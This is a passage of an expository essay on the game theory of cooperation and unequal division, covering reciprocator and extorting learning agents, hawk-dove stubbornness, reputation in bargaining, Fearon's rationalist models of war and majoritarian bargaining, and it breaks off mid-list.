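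The team learner also made turn-taking more likely. In one game, mutual cooperation paid 3 each, while a lone defector earned 9 and a lone cooperator lost 1. Players who took turns defecting could average 4 each. Two selfish learners usually failed to cooperate at all, whereas a pair with one team learner usually learned to take turns.

In Chicken, which McAvoy and colleagues call the snowdrift game, selfish learners often settled into a pattern where the same player gave way every round. Adding a team learner usually produced a fair and efficient outcome. Team learning was less reliable in the stag hunt, where cooperating gives the best result, but only if both players do it. Even two team learners could get stuck in an inefficient outcome, because neither could raise the total payoff alone.

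McAvoy and colleagues then allowed players to change their learning rule. Selfish learning did well when players switched rules about as often as they updated their strategies. When they switched rules less often, other rules displaced selfish learning in many of the games, because a team learner had time to recover the payoff it lost early on by cooperating.

These results suggest that a player who wants a high payoff in the long run may do better by not pursuing it at every step. This partly supports the view that more intelligent agents cooperate, but the advantage depends on patience and on a partner who responds. Unlike selfish learners, team learners also have to know how much their partners earn.

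### A player who infers what the partner values

Team learners respond to payoffs without inferring their partner's motives. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces a player that does infer them, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff plus a share of each other player's payoff, and that share equals the probability it assigns to that player also being a Reciprocator.

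Suppose a donor can pay 1 to give a partner 3. A Reciprocator gives if three times its estimate of the probability that the partner is also a Reciprocator exceeds 1, so the estimate must be above 1/3. It starts at 50%, so it gives to strangers. Suppose it divides the other 50% equally between selfish partners, who never give, and altruistic partners, who always give, and that everyone does the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time. If a stranger keeps the money, the Reciprocator lowers its estimate from 50% to 9% and stops giving. If the stranger gives, the estimate rises to 66%.

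A refusal is weaker evidence of selfishness if the partner had just been refused, because a Reciprocator might also have refused in that position. The Bayesian Reciprocator therefore has to consider what its partner believes about it. In principle, each player could go on modelling the other's model of them forever. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by assuming that players know which events they have both seen and work out what an outsider would conclude from them.

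In one of the two simulated settings, every decision had different costs and benefits, and Reciprocators competed with selfish and altruistic players in a population of ten. Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs interacted at least three times. With nine interactions, they remained the most common as long as players took unintended actions less than 30% of the time.

Reciprocators could also succeed when no pair met twice, provided that enough players watched each other's decisions. They could still succeed when more than 20% of actions were unintended, but selfish players took over when observers misread 7.5% of actions or more. Players who have seen different things but believe they saw the same thing reach conflicting judgements about who deserves help.

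The other setting was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in a population of 100. The Reciprocator's rivals were constant defection, unconditional cooperation, tit for tat, generous tit for tat, win-stay-lose-shift, a strategy called Forgiver, and an extorter with a factor of 2. Without Reciprocators, constant defection was the most common strategy unless errors were rare, games were long or cooperation was very profitable. Adding Reciprocators let cooperation survive in many more conditions, and they were the most common strategy in nearly all the conditions tested. Cooperation among the simpler strategies broke down at error rates above 10%, but the Reciprocator was still the most common strategy at two to three times that rate. It weighs a defection against everything else it has observed, so it forgives a trusted partner's mistake more readily than a stranger's.

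The comparison favours the Reciprocator in some respects. The Reciprocator starts with a list of the types it may meet and assigns a 50% probability to a stranger being another Reciprocator. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues varied this probability and got similar results, but the list always included the competitors' types.

The selfish competitor maximised its payoff from the current decision and did not give in order to receive more later. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting its values, since the behaviour is the signal. That holds for the players in the simulation, but a far-sighted selfish player could behave like a Reciprocator until the last profitable moment and then stop. The simulations show that players who model others do better than reflexive or short-sighted selfish players, but not whether they would do better than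 far-sighted selfish ones.

The Reciprocator doesn't treat everyone fairly either. It values only the payoffs of players it judges to be like itself, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call parochial. Its formula implies that once it has identified an unconditional altruist, it gives no weight to that player's payoff and takes as much as it can. It took longer to tell altruists from other Reciprocators than to identify selfish players, so altruists were partly protected in short games.

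### Learning agents that extort each other

Press and Dyson's extorters hold each other at 1 point because neither ever changes strategy. Extorters who keep learning may do better. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed in 2025. An agent that can influence how its opponent learns first learns to extort a naive learner. When two such agents meet, each tries to make the other more cooperative, and both end up cooperating.

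To do this, some earlier methods gave an agent a fixed assumption about how its opponent learned, while others divided agents into naive learners that updated quickly and shapers that updated slowly. Weis and colleagues asked whether ordinary training could produce the same result in agents that play both roles.

The study trained small neural networks on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. In each round, both players earned 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. Each network played half of its games against another learner and half against a random strategy based on the last round. It wasn't told which opponent it had, so it had to work this out from the moves and adapt during the game. Adapting this way, without changing the network's parameters, is called in-context learning. Training updated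 the parameters only between games.

Networks trained like this came to cooperate with each other under two different training methods. Networks ended up defecting instead when Weis and colleagues had them play only against other learners, or gave them information about the opponent's identity at the start. Knowing the opponent removed the need to adapt during the game, so neither network could influence the other through that adaptation.

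To trace how cooperation arose, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages:

1. They trained a network against random strategies until it could identify an opponent and find a good reply within a single game.
2. They froze this network's parameters and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Within each game, each extorter pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforced the change.

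Mutual extortion therefore turned into cooperation, but more reliably under one of the two training methods. In that method, the network predicted how the game would continue and used the predictions to choose its moves, and cooperation between its extorters lasted. The other method, standard advantage actor-critic, reinforces moves that lead to better results than expected. Its extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to mutual defection. They had also exploited the frozen network more effectively in the second stage, earning about 1.25 points a round, compared with 0.9 under the predictive method and 1 for mutual cooperation.

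The game's fixed length is another reason for caution. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds because their networks were too small to treat a game of that length differently from an endless one. A more capable agent might learn to reason backward from the known final round, which undermines cooperation, so extra ability could undo the cooperation that simpler agents had learned.

When both players cooperate in this game, they also split the payoff equally, because each earns 1. The extorters therefore did not face the choice that players face in the demand game or in a MAD Chairs caste, between an equal division and an unequal one that wastes nothing.

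## Stubborn players against rational ones

A player who cannot adjust can force a player who can adjust to give way. Suppose a driver has to merge every morning in front of a truck whose driver never looks. The truck driver has no plan and may not know that anyone else wants the lane. The merging driver understands the situation, so he brakes every time. Being more intelligent wouldn't help him, because braking is already the best response to a truck that will not slow down.

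This is the most serious form of the worry about unaware agents. The truck driver needs no strategy, whereas an extorter has to choose its probabilities carefully.

### Hawks among clever players

The hawk-dove game, the biologists' version of Chicken, shows how far stubbornness can spread. Two players want a prize worth V. If both fight, each is equally likely to win, and the loser pays a cost C. Hardwired hawks always fight. Clever players recognise hawks and yield to them, but share the prize with one another. With V = 2 and C = 4, the average payoffs are as follows:

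| | Against a hawk | Against a clever player |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 |
| Clever player earns | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

If a proportion h of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3h on average and a clever player earns 1 − h. When 10% are hawks, they earn 1.7 and clever players earn 0.9, so hawks spread. At 80%, hawks earn −0.4 and clever players earn 0.2, so hawks decline. The two types earn the same when half the population are hawks; in general, this proportion is V/C.

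Cleverness therefore does not drive hawks out. At the balance point everyone earns 0.5, half of what they would earn without hawks. Hawks become rarer as losing a fight does more harm, and would settle at 10% with C = 20. If the harm is less than the prize is worth, hawks take over completely.

Clever players do drive out another hardwired type, the dove, who offers to share with everyone and retreats from any fight. A clever player who recognises a dove can take the whole prize. Against a hawk, however, a clever player does no better than a dove would by retreating automatically, so the hawks remain.

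The result depends on resistance lowering the resisting player's payoff. A clever player who resists a hawk earns −1 instead of 0, but turn-takers who are due to lose in MAD Chairs can resist a stubborn player without earning less.

### Does evolution favour rational players?

Banerjee and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior*, studied populations in which some players follow a fixed program and others choose the best reply. They compared two cases, which Mohlin (2009) describes in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*: rational players either know what each opponent will do or know only how common each strategy is in the population.

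The difference matters in hawk-dove. The table applies the payoffs above to a population with 20% hawks.

| What the rational players know | Each hawk earns | Each rational player earns |
|---|---|---|
| What each opponent will do | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Only how common fighting is | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second case, rational players fight 37.5% of the time, so a player's opponent, stubborn or rational, fights half the time overall. At that rate, fighting and yielding have the same expected payoff.

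When rational players can recognise their opponents, their earnings rise from 0.5 to 0.8, because they can safely share with one another. Hawks gain more, from 0.5 to 1.4, because no rational player fights a hawk by mistake. Hawks then spread until they make up half the population, which brings the rational players back to 0.5. Without recognition, hawks have no advantage, but nothing removes them while they make up less than half the population.

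### The tyranny of the weak

A limited player can also benefit from facing an opponent with unlimited reasoning ability. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, call this "the tyranny of the weak". In their repeated game, one player must use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, while the other player has no such limit. Each state determines the machine's move, and the opponent's move determines the next state.

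Gilboa and Samet study a game between an unlimited player and one restricted to connected automata, machines that an opponent can always lead from any state to any other. The unlimited player can therefore experiment without lasting damage, work out how the machine behaves and then settle on the best reply. They show that this player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any alternative whatever machine it faces. They also show that the restricted player can sometimes exploit this to "blackmail" the unlimited one.

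A simple machine can do this in the earlier game of grabbing and sharing, where two sharers earn 0.5 each, two grabbers 0.2 each, and a lone grabber takes 1. It has three states:

1. Grab. If the opponent shares, go to state 2. Otherwise stay here.
2. Grab. If the opponent shares, go to state 3. Otherwise go back to state 1.
3. Share, then go back to state 1.

An opponent who goes along with this earns 0, 0 and 1 in every three rounds, an average of 1/3, while the machine averages 2/3. An opponent who always grabs earns only 0.2 a round. Refusing doesn't change how the machine plays, just as it doesn't change an extorter's strategy that runs unattended, so a patient opponent will accept the smaller share.

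The machine's simplicity doesn't explain its success, since a one-state machine that always shares is even simpler and would earn nothing against the same opponent. Someone has to choose a profitable form of stubbornness, or evolution has to select it. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, separates the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of choosing it, and a very capable player may choose a simple machine.

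Blackmail of this kind is impossible in a zero-sum game, because one player's gain is the other's loss and there is no joint gain for the stronger player to accept a small share of. Gilboa and Samet prove that the unlimited player can then hold the weaker player to the payoff that player could guarantee itself, whichever finite automaton it picks.

If both players use finite machines, however, being somewhat more complex brings little advantage, even in zero-sum games. Ben-Porath shows that the weaker player can defend itself by choosing a sequence of moves at random and repeating it. If the weaker player's machine has n states and the stronger player's has n² or n³, the stronger player's advantage disappears as n grows. To keep an advantage, the stronger player needs a machine whose size grows exponentially with n.

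In Ben-Porath's proof, the larger machine first identifies which n-state machine it is facing and then plays the best reply. This method requires up to n times as many states as there are possible n-state machines. If each player has two actions, the larger machine may need 128 states to beat any two-state machine, 17,496 to beat any three-state machine and about 1.6 billion to beat any five-state machine.

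Ben-Porath also extends the result to games that are not zero-sum. As the two players' machines grow, the possible equilibrium payoffs approach those of the folk theorem, provided neither machine becomes exponentially larger than the other. A moderate advantage in memory or computing power therefore doesn't determine how the players divide the gains. In the grabbing game, even an exponential advantage could not hold the weaker player below the guaranteed 0.2.

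### Pretending to be obstinate

Rational players can profit from stubbornness too, if others believe they might be stubborn. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two players dividing a sum that is worth less to them the longer they take to agree. Each player has a small chance of being obstinate, which means always demanding the same share and accepting nothing less. A rational player can make the same demand and hope that the other gives in.

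If only one player might be obstinate and the players can make offers frequently, that player almost immediately gets the share an obstinate player would demand, however small the chance of obstinacy. The player known to be rational gains nothing by waiting, because the other will keep pretending to be obstinate. Abreu and Gul credit this result to the game theorist Roger Myerson.

If each player might be stubborn, the two enter a war of attrition. Suppose each demands 60% and any agreement loses value at a rate of 10% a day. A player who gives in gets 0.4, so waiting a day loses them about 0.04. If the other player gives in first, they get 0.6 instead, a gain of 0.2. So each player is willing to keep waiting only if the other gives in at a rate of about 20% a day.

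As time passes without a concession, each player becomes more convinced that the other is obstinate. If each starts with a 1% chance of being obstinate, every rational player gives in within about 23 days. A rational player can expect to get only 0.4, less than the 0.5 each would get from an immediate equal split.

A player who is more likely to be obstinate does better. In equilibrium, a rational opponent who starts with the weaker reputation often gives in immediately. Abreu and Gul's formulas give these results for the same demands and the same impatience:

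| Chance that Player 1 is obstinate | Chance that Player 2 is obstinate | A rational Player 1 expects | A rational Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Player 1 is rational in every row and benefits only because the other player suspects that player 1 is stubborn. A few truly stubborn players in a population can therefore change how everyone else bargains.

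The same model can also produce equal shares. Abreu and Gul let players choose among many obstinate demands, then let the chance that either player is truly obstinate shrink towards zero. Delay disappears, and the players' shares become inversely proportional to their impatience. Two equally patient players split the sum equally, while a player who is half as impatient as the other gets two thirds. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) found that a wide enough range of obstinate types also singles out one division in repeated games where players can offer each other binding contracts, although the folk theorem alone would allow many.

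These predictions depend on what kinds of stubbornness players suspect in each other. Abreu and Gul give the example of a player who demands a certain share but would secretly accept anything above 80% of that share. An opponent could then make an offer that such a player would accept and a rational one would refuse, which can change the outcome.

*Bargaining and reputation*, by Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, reports laboratory experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model in which participants imitated the stubborn types that the experimenters had introduced. The participants also made aggressive demands too often and held out longer than the theory predicts.

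### When adapting slowly pays

A player can benefit from being hard to move without being completely inflexible. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found in *The Red King Effect* that when two species benefit each other, the slower-evolving one is likely to get the larger share. The title contrasts with the "Red Queen", biologists' name for the idea that species evolving in response to each other must keep changing to hold their position, which favours fast evolution. In a companion chapter with the same main title, they compare slow evolution to tying a species' hands, which commits it to its threats.

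*The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, by Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), models a game between members of two populations. Each player can insist on the arrangement it prefers or yield. If only one insists, it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing, and if both yield, each gets k. Both populations follow the replicator dynamics, but one adapts faster.

When k = 1.5, the game is a form of Chicken, and insisting pays more than yielding only if fewer than a third of the other population insist. If 60% of each population insist at first, yielding pays better on both sides, so both begin to back down. The share that insists falls below a third first in the faster population. Insisting then pays better for the slower population, so more of its members insist again, and it ends up with 2 to the other's 1.

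If only 20% of each population insist at first, speed helps. Both populations begin to insist more, and the faster one passes the threshold of a third first, which forces the slower one to yield. But slowness helps from more starting points, and a population very much slower than the other gets its preferred arrangement from two thirds of them. With k = 0, the threshold for insisting rises to two thirds, and the slower population wins from only a third of starting points. The advantage shifts from the faster population to the slower one as k rises past 1.

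Veller and colleagues then studied finite populations in which rare mutations occasionally overturn an established arrangement. They separated several causes of fast evolution, including short generations, frequent mutation and strong selection, in which payoff differences greatly affect reproduction. For high values of k such as 1.5, the population under weaker selection did better in the short run but worse in the long run, when generation time and mutation rate made no difference. For low values of k, weaker selection was a disadvantage at first but an advantage in the long run.

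In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also shift the advantage from one side to the other. A slow learner can therefore win in games like Chicken, but the advantage may not last. Veller and colleagues found that in purely antagonistic games, faster evolution helps whatever its cause.

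### When sophisticated players take over

Repeating the same game favours simple players, because a fixed habit that suits the game never becomes outdated. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, by Robalino and Robson (2014), examines games that keep changing. Players move one after another, and each final position leads to an outcome drawn at random from a growing set. Sophisticated players learn which outcomes others prefer by watching their choices, and use this in new games. Naive players treat every new situation as unrelated to earlier ones and learn only from their own payoffs.

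Sophisticated players have far less to learn. A two-stage game with two actions at each stage has four final positions. Ten outcomes can fill these positions in 10,000 ways, each a different game, but a sophisticated player only needs to know how an opponent ranks 45 pairs of outcomes. With twenty outcomes, there are 160,000 possible games but only 190 pairs.

Robalino and Robson prove that if new outcomes arrive at an intermediate rate, sophisticated players eventually make up the whole population in every role, even if sophistication carries a small penalty. They contrast this with earlier models, such as one by Dale Stahl, that tended to favor less intelligent players whose fixed strategies happened to suit the game.

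Other work also suggests that novelty matters. *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* reports simulated tournaments in which tit for tat did very badly when the games varied, while agents that reasoned about goals could adapt. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds that having a separate habit for each new kind of interaction may take more resources than one general method, which could favour rational agents.

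However, Robalino and Robson's model leaves out the stubborn players who cause the problem in hawk-dove. If an action is best whatever the others do, every player takes it, even a naive one. A person who on principle rejects low offers in the ultimatum game breaks this rule, because accepting always pays more. The populations are also so large that nobody can gain by building a reputation for toughness, as Abreu and Gul's bargainers do. Sophistication doesn't bring equal shares in this model either, because a proposer in an ultimatum game who has learned that responders accept any positive amount will offer very little.

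Mohlin's model gives a more mixed result. His players differ in how many steps ahead they reason about others. Type 0 chooses at random, and each higher type chooses the best reply to the types below it. In some games where reasoning one step further is always an advantage, evolution leads to the highest types. In hawk-dove, different types survive together, whether or not players can partly observe each other's type.

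Hawk-dove with V = 2 and C = 6 shows why in the simplest version of the model, where each type expects to meet only the type just below it. Type 1 yields because it expects opponents to fight half the time, which makes fighting too risky. Type 2 expects opponents to yield, so it fights. If only these two types exist, type 2 settles at a third of the population, where both types earn the same. The hawks are the more sophisticated players here, but they still don't take over. Mohlin leaves out the effort of reasoning, and including it would strengthen the case for the lower types.

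Looking further ahead can also be a disadvantage. *Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players choose how early they will find out when the game ends, and sometimes observe each other's foresight. If the chance of observing it is neither very small nor close to certain, players who look one step ahead can coexist stably with players who look three steps ahead. A partner can trust a short-sighted player for longer, because a player who doesn't know the end is near has no reason to start defecting.

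Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, reach a similar conclusion with players who differ in how deeply they model each other. Less sophisticated players persisted even though sophistication carried no biological penalty. In competitive games, the most sophisticated players lacked the information to exploit less sophisticated ones fully, and cooperative games favoured lower levels of sophistication.

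### Hawks that meet hawks, and rational players who commit

Hawks do well only when they meet players who yield. If they meet each other more often than chance, they destroy more of their own gains. With the original payoffs, V = 2 and C = 4, and the measure of correlation that Skyrms used for fair and greedy players, the proportion of hawks at the balance point falls quickly:

| Correlation | Hawks in the population | Everyone's average earnings |
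|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 1/3 or more | 0% | 1.00 |

Hawks can keep their advantage permanently if they never meet one another. When members of one group play only members of another, one group can consist entirely of hawks and the other entirely of players who yield. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* reports an experiment in which people played hawk-dove continuously for 120 seconds at a time. Play settled close to the expected mixture of fighting and yielding when everyone belonged to a single population, but it moved towards a very unequal outcome, with one side fighting and the other yielding, when the same people played in two separate populations.

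Rational players could also commit to fighting hawks while still sharing with everyone else. A hawk would then earn −1 in every encounter. The committed players would earn 1 − 2h on average, where h is the fraction of hawks. This is more than −1 unless everyone is a hawk, so hawks would die out.

However, each rational player prefers to leave the fighting to others. While hawks remain, a rational player who yields to them earns 1 − h, more than one who is committed to fighting them. Once the hawks are gone, both kinds of rational player earn 1, so the yielding kind can become more common by chance. If yielding players exceed two thirds of the population, a new hawk earns more than 1, and hawks can spread again.

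Committing to fight hawks works better against people who are still deciding how stubborn to be. Someone choosing a machine to play hawk-dove would earn 2 a round by sending a hawk against players who yield. Against players known to fight hawks and share with others, a hawk would earn −1 and a machine that shares would earn 1. A hawk already in place cannot respond to this threat, so fighting it is worthwhile only if its losses make hawks rarer or persuade its owner to replace it.

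## Division when some players can overpower or outvote others

Hawks in the hawk-dove game never back down, but they are no stronger than other players, since each side is equally likely to win a fight. An agent that would nearly always win, like the pharaoh in the LessWrong reader's objection, may have no need to share, however well it understands the game.

### When one victory settles everything

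Suppose two sides divide a resource worth 1 in every round, and the stronger side can fight a single war for all of it. Fighting costs the stronger side C. With probability p, it wins and takes the whole resource in every round from then on. Otherwise it gets nothing. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, uses a model of this kind, in which the winner of a war sets the division permanently.

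War is worth p/(1 − δ) − C to the stronger side, while a peaceful share of s in every round is worth s/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that the stronger side accepts peace only if

s ≥ p − C(1 − δ).

The table gives the weaker side's prospects when p = 0.95 and a war costs each side 1.

| δ | Value of the whole resource over all rounds | Most that the weaker side can keep per round | Least that the weaker side will accept per round |
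|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.049 |

Patience hurts the weaker side here because war causes the same loss however long the winner keeps the prize. In the earlier game of grabbing and sharing, patience made equal sharing possible because the victim of a grab could grab back in every later round. A defeated side can't do that, and unlike losers in MAD Chairs, it can't spoil the winner's rounds without losing something itself. Patience also strengthens the weaker side's threat to fight, but that threat never secures more than 0.05, its chance of winning. An equal split survives only if δ is 0.55 or less.

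This effect depends on the war causing only a one-off loss. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that such a loss becomes negligible beside an endless future, whereas permanent destruction of part of the resource still matters to patient players. If war destroyed a tenth of the resource in every later round, the stronger side would accept 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 at any δ, and the weaker side could always keep up to 0.145.

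Repetition does not help a player who may not survive the first betrayal. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Tit for tat does not protect either of them, because the one who is shot dead cannot retaliate.

Strength does not have to lead to fighting. Fearon argues that because war is wasteful, there is always some division that both sides would prefer to fighting. In his model, strength determines the terms of peace, and a rational stronger side takes its large share without a war.

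Rational sides may still fight when they disagree about who would win. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50%. If Russia's estimate was 95%, the two sides' expected shares added up to 145% of what there was to divide. Japan knew more about its own army than Russia did, but Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and if Japan had revealed its war plan, the plan would have been less likely to work. More intelligent leaders would have faced the same difficulty.

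### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides that agree on who would win can also fight if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose they are evenly matched today, but one side's chance of winning will rise to 60% in the next round and stay there. Let δ be 0.9 and let a war cost each side 1. The rising side proposes a division in every round, and the other side accepts it or fights.

From the second round on, the declining side could expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 from a war. The rising side will therefore leave it 0.3 a round, which is also worth 3. Even if the declining side gets the whole resource today, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to it. It fights today because war is worth more, at 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

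Both sides would prefer an equal split forever, which is worth 5 to each. The rising side would gladly promise this, but once it is stronger it will gain by breaking the promise, and the declining side knows it. Game theorists call this a commitment problem. If p₁ is the rising side's chance of winning today and p₂ its chance later, Fearon shows that the declining side attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)².

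In the example, the declining side attacks if the rising side's chance of winning will exceed about 57%. If δ were 0.8, the same two sides would keep the peace, because the declining side would care less about the poor terms it faced later.

Fearon stresses that a declining side may attack because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not expect to be attacked. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the war, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one. He adds that a rising side can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. Under an old European practice called compensation, states that gained territory were expected to allow their rivals matching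 gains.

Powell found the same problem behind several other kinds of conflict. If striking first brings a large advantage, a side that negotiates instead gives that advantage to its opponent. If the disputed territory is a source of military strength, a side that concedes some of it now will be weaker later. In each case, peace fails when power shifts by more in one round than the sides save by not fighting.

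If the sides are very patient and war permanently destroys 10% of the resource, Powell's condition implies that the declining side attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 11 percentage points. If war destroys 20%, the fall has to exceed 25 points. If the loss from war is one-off rather than permanent, very patient sides would fight over almost any shift in the chance of winning.

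Gradual shifts in power can be peaceful but unfair. Powell describes an unpublished model by Fearon in which each piece of territory that changes hands makes the side that gains it slightly stronger. The stronger side makes a series of demands, each as large as the other side will accept without fighting.

The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligent machines. It argues that a state about to fall far behind might attack first, mainly because the leading state could not commit to sharing power once it was far ahead.

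### When the weaker side fights harder

So far, each side's chance of winning has been fixed. If the sides choose how much to spend on fighting, the weaker one may do better than its resources suggest. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), he explains that poorer contenders have more reason to fight hard, and that the richer side gains relative to the poorer only if conflict is decisive enough.

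Heley (2022) gives the equations in a page also called *The Paradox of Power*. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which they split according to how much each spent on fighting. If they spend F₁ and F₂, the first side gets F₁ᵐ/(F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ) of the pool, where m measures how decisive conflict is. A side that spends twice as much as its opponent gets twice as much when m is 1, but 16 times as much when m is 4.

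The table applies these equations to the simplest case, where each unit spent on production adds one unit to the pool. The richer side has 80 units and the poorer side has 20.

| Decisiveness, m | Richer side spends on fighting | Poorer side spends on fighting | Left to divide | Richer side gets | Poorer side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7 | 20 | 55.3 | 30.6 | 24.7 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 20 | 49.4 | 41.8 | 7.6 |

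The poorer side produces nothing and puts all its resources into fighting, because most of what it can win comes from the richer side's production. It starts with 20% of the resources and ends up with 45% of the income when m is 1, but only 15% when m is 4. In both cases, fighting wastes about half of what the two sides could have produced. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model in laboratory experiments and found support for the paradox.

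The weaker side still needs enough resources to compete effectively. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, analyses two equally skilled nations competing for a prize that neither yet owns. If the prize is worth 100 and each nation has at least 25 to spend, each spends 25 and has an average gain of 25 after costs, even if one is far richer. If the poorer nation has only 4 to spend, the average gains after costs are 16 for the poorer nation and 64 for the richer one.

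The paradox therefore offers some protection to a moderately weaker side that can keep fighting over each round's income, but little to a side that has almost nothing to fight with or that one defeat would eliminate.

### When animals share and when one dominates

Animals that live together often contest food or territory with the same rivals many times. In *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019) asked when such rivals would share and when the weaker would give way. In their model, two animals repeatedly play hawk-dove over a resource worth 1. If both fight, the stronger animal wins with a fixed probability. Fighting reduces the payoffs of both the winner and the loser, and the loser gets none of the resource.

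Hall and colleagues first assumed that the animals knew each other's strength. They ran tournaments between seven strategies that used this knowledge and nine that did not. Only one strategy was evolutionarily stable by itself at all the costs they tested. It plays tit for tat if fighting has a positive value for both animals but is worth less than half the resource to the animal using the strategy. Otherwise, it plays an equilibrium of the single-round game.

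The table shows what happens when both animals use this strategy and a fight reduces the winner's payoff by 0.1. The percentages, which follow from the model's formulas, are the stronger animal's chance of winning a fight.

| Cost of losing a fight | They share | They keep fighting | The weaker gives way every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | below 64% | 64% to 82% | above 82% |
| 0.6 | below 60% | never | above 60% |
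| 1.2 | never | never | always |

The animals share only if the stronger one earns less from fighting than from taking half the resource, and the weaker one can still gain by fighting back. Suppose losing a fight reduces an animal's payoff by 0.2 and the stronger animal wins 70% of fights. The stronger animal earns 0.57 from an average fight, so it refuses to share. The weaker animal earns 0.13, which is more than it would get by yielding, so they keep fighting. If losing reduces the payoff by 1.2 instead, the weaker animal loses on average by fighting, so it yields even to an opponent that is barely stronger.

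Hall and colleagues divided the possible costs of winning and losing into six regimes. With this strategy, all three outcomes are possible in one regime, only sharing and dominance in two, and only dominance in the other three. They concluded that sharing is stable only when the costs of fighting are low and the animals are similar in strength.

The researchers then assumed that animals could learn their relative strength only by fighting. The most successful strategies fought for a limited period and then settled into a lasting relationship. Some started with an optimistic estimate of the animal's strength, as if it had already won several fights, which kept strong animals from giving up after an unlucky loss. Animals took longer to settle when their chance of winning was close to a point where their best strategy would change.

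A population of grim trigger players did surprisingly well under these conditions. They shared every round, but if a newcomer started a fight to test its strength, they fought it in every later round. Even a fairly strong newcomer would probably have earned more by never fighting. But in the tournaments where animals knew their strength from the start, at least one of the informed strategies could invade a grim trigger population. Equal sharing between unequal animals was therefore less secure when they knew who was stronger, and so when they were more intelligent in the sense of being better at judging others.

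### Majorities that take everything

Voting can give a group power over an individual who is as strong as each of its members. *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* (Kalandrakis, 2004) studies three legislators who divide a new dollar in every round. One legislator, chosen at random, proposes a division. If a majority approves, the proposal takes effect. Otherwise, they repeat the previous round's division.

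Kalandrakis found an equilibrium in which the proposer eventually takes the whole dollar in every round, whatever the discount factor or the first division. Once some other member has nothing, the proposer can win that member's vote without offering any money. Suppose Ann took everything last time and Bob is now the proposer. Bob needs one more vote, and Cat loses nothing by letting him take the dollar, because she would also get nothing if the old division stood.

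*Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* extends the result to committees in which some members may be more likely than others to make the proposal. In these committees, the proposer takes everything from the third round on. Patience does not change this, so far-sighted members are no better at sharing each round than short-sighted ones.

If all three members are equally likely to propose, none has a lasting advantage. Each wins a third of the time, much as if they were taking turns at random. But a member who makes 60% of the proposals gets 60% of the money, and any member who needs some income in every round will not reliably get it.

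A player with a permanent veto keeps winning because it can block any proposal that would reduce its share, while the other members compete to be part of the majority. In Nunnari's *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, the veto holder eventually gets almost everything, although this takes longer when the legislators are patient.

In Kalandrakis's equilibrium, members consider only the division currently in force, and ignore who proposed or voted for what in the past. Members who remember can agree to share equally. Suppose they start with a third each, with δ = 0.9, and adopt two rules:

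- If anyone proposes a different split, the others reject it and from then on divide the dollar between the two of them.
- Anyone who helps to pass a forbidden proposal becomes the outsider instead.

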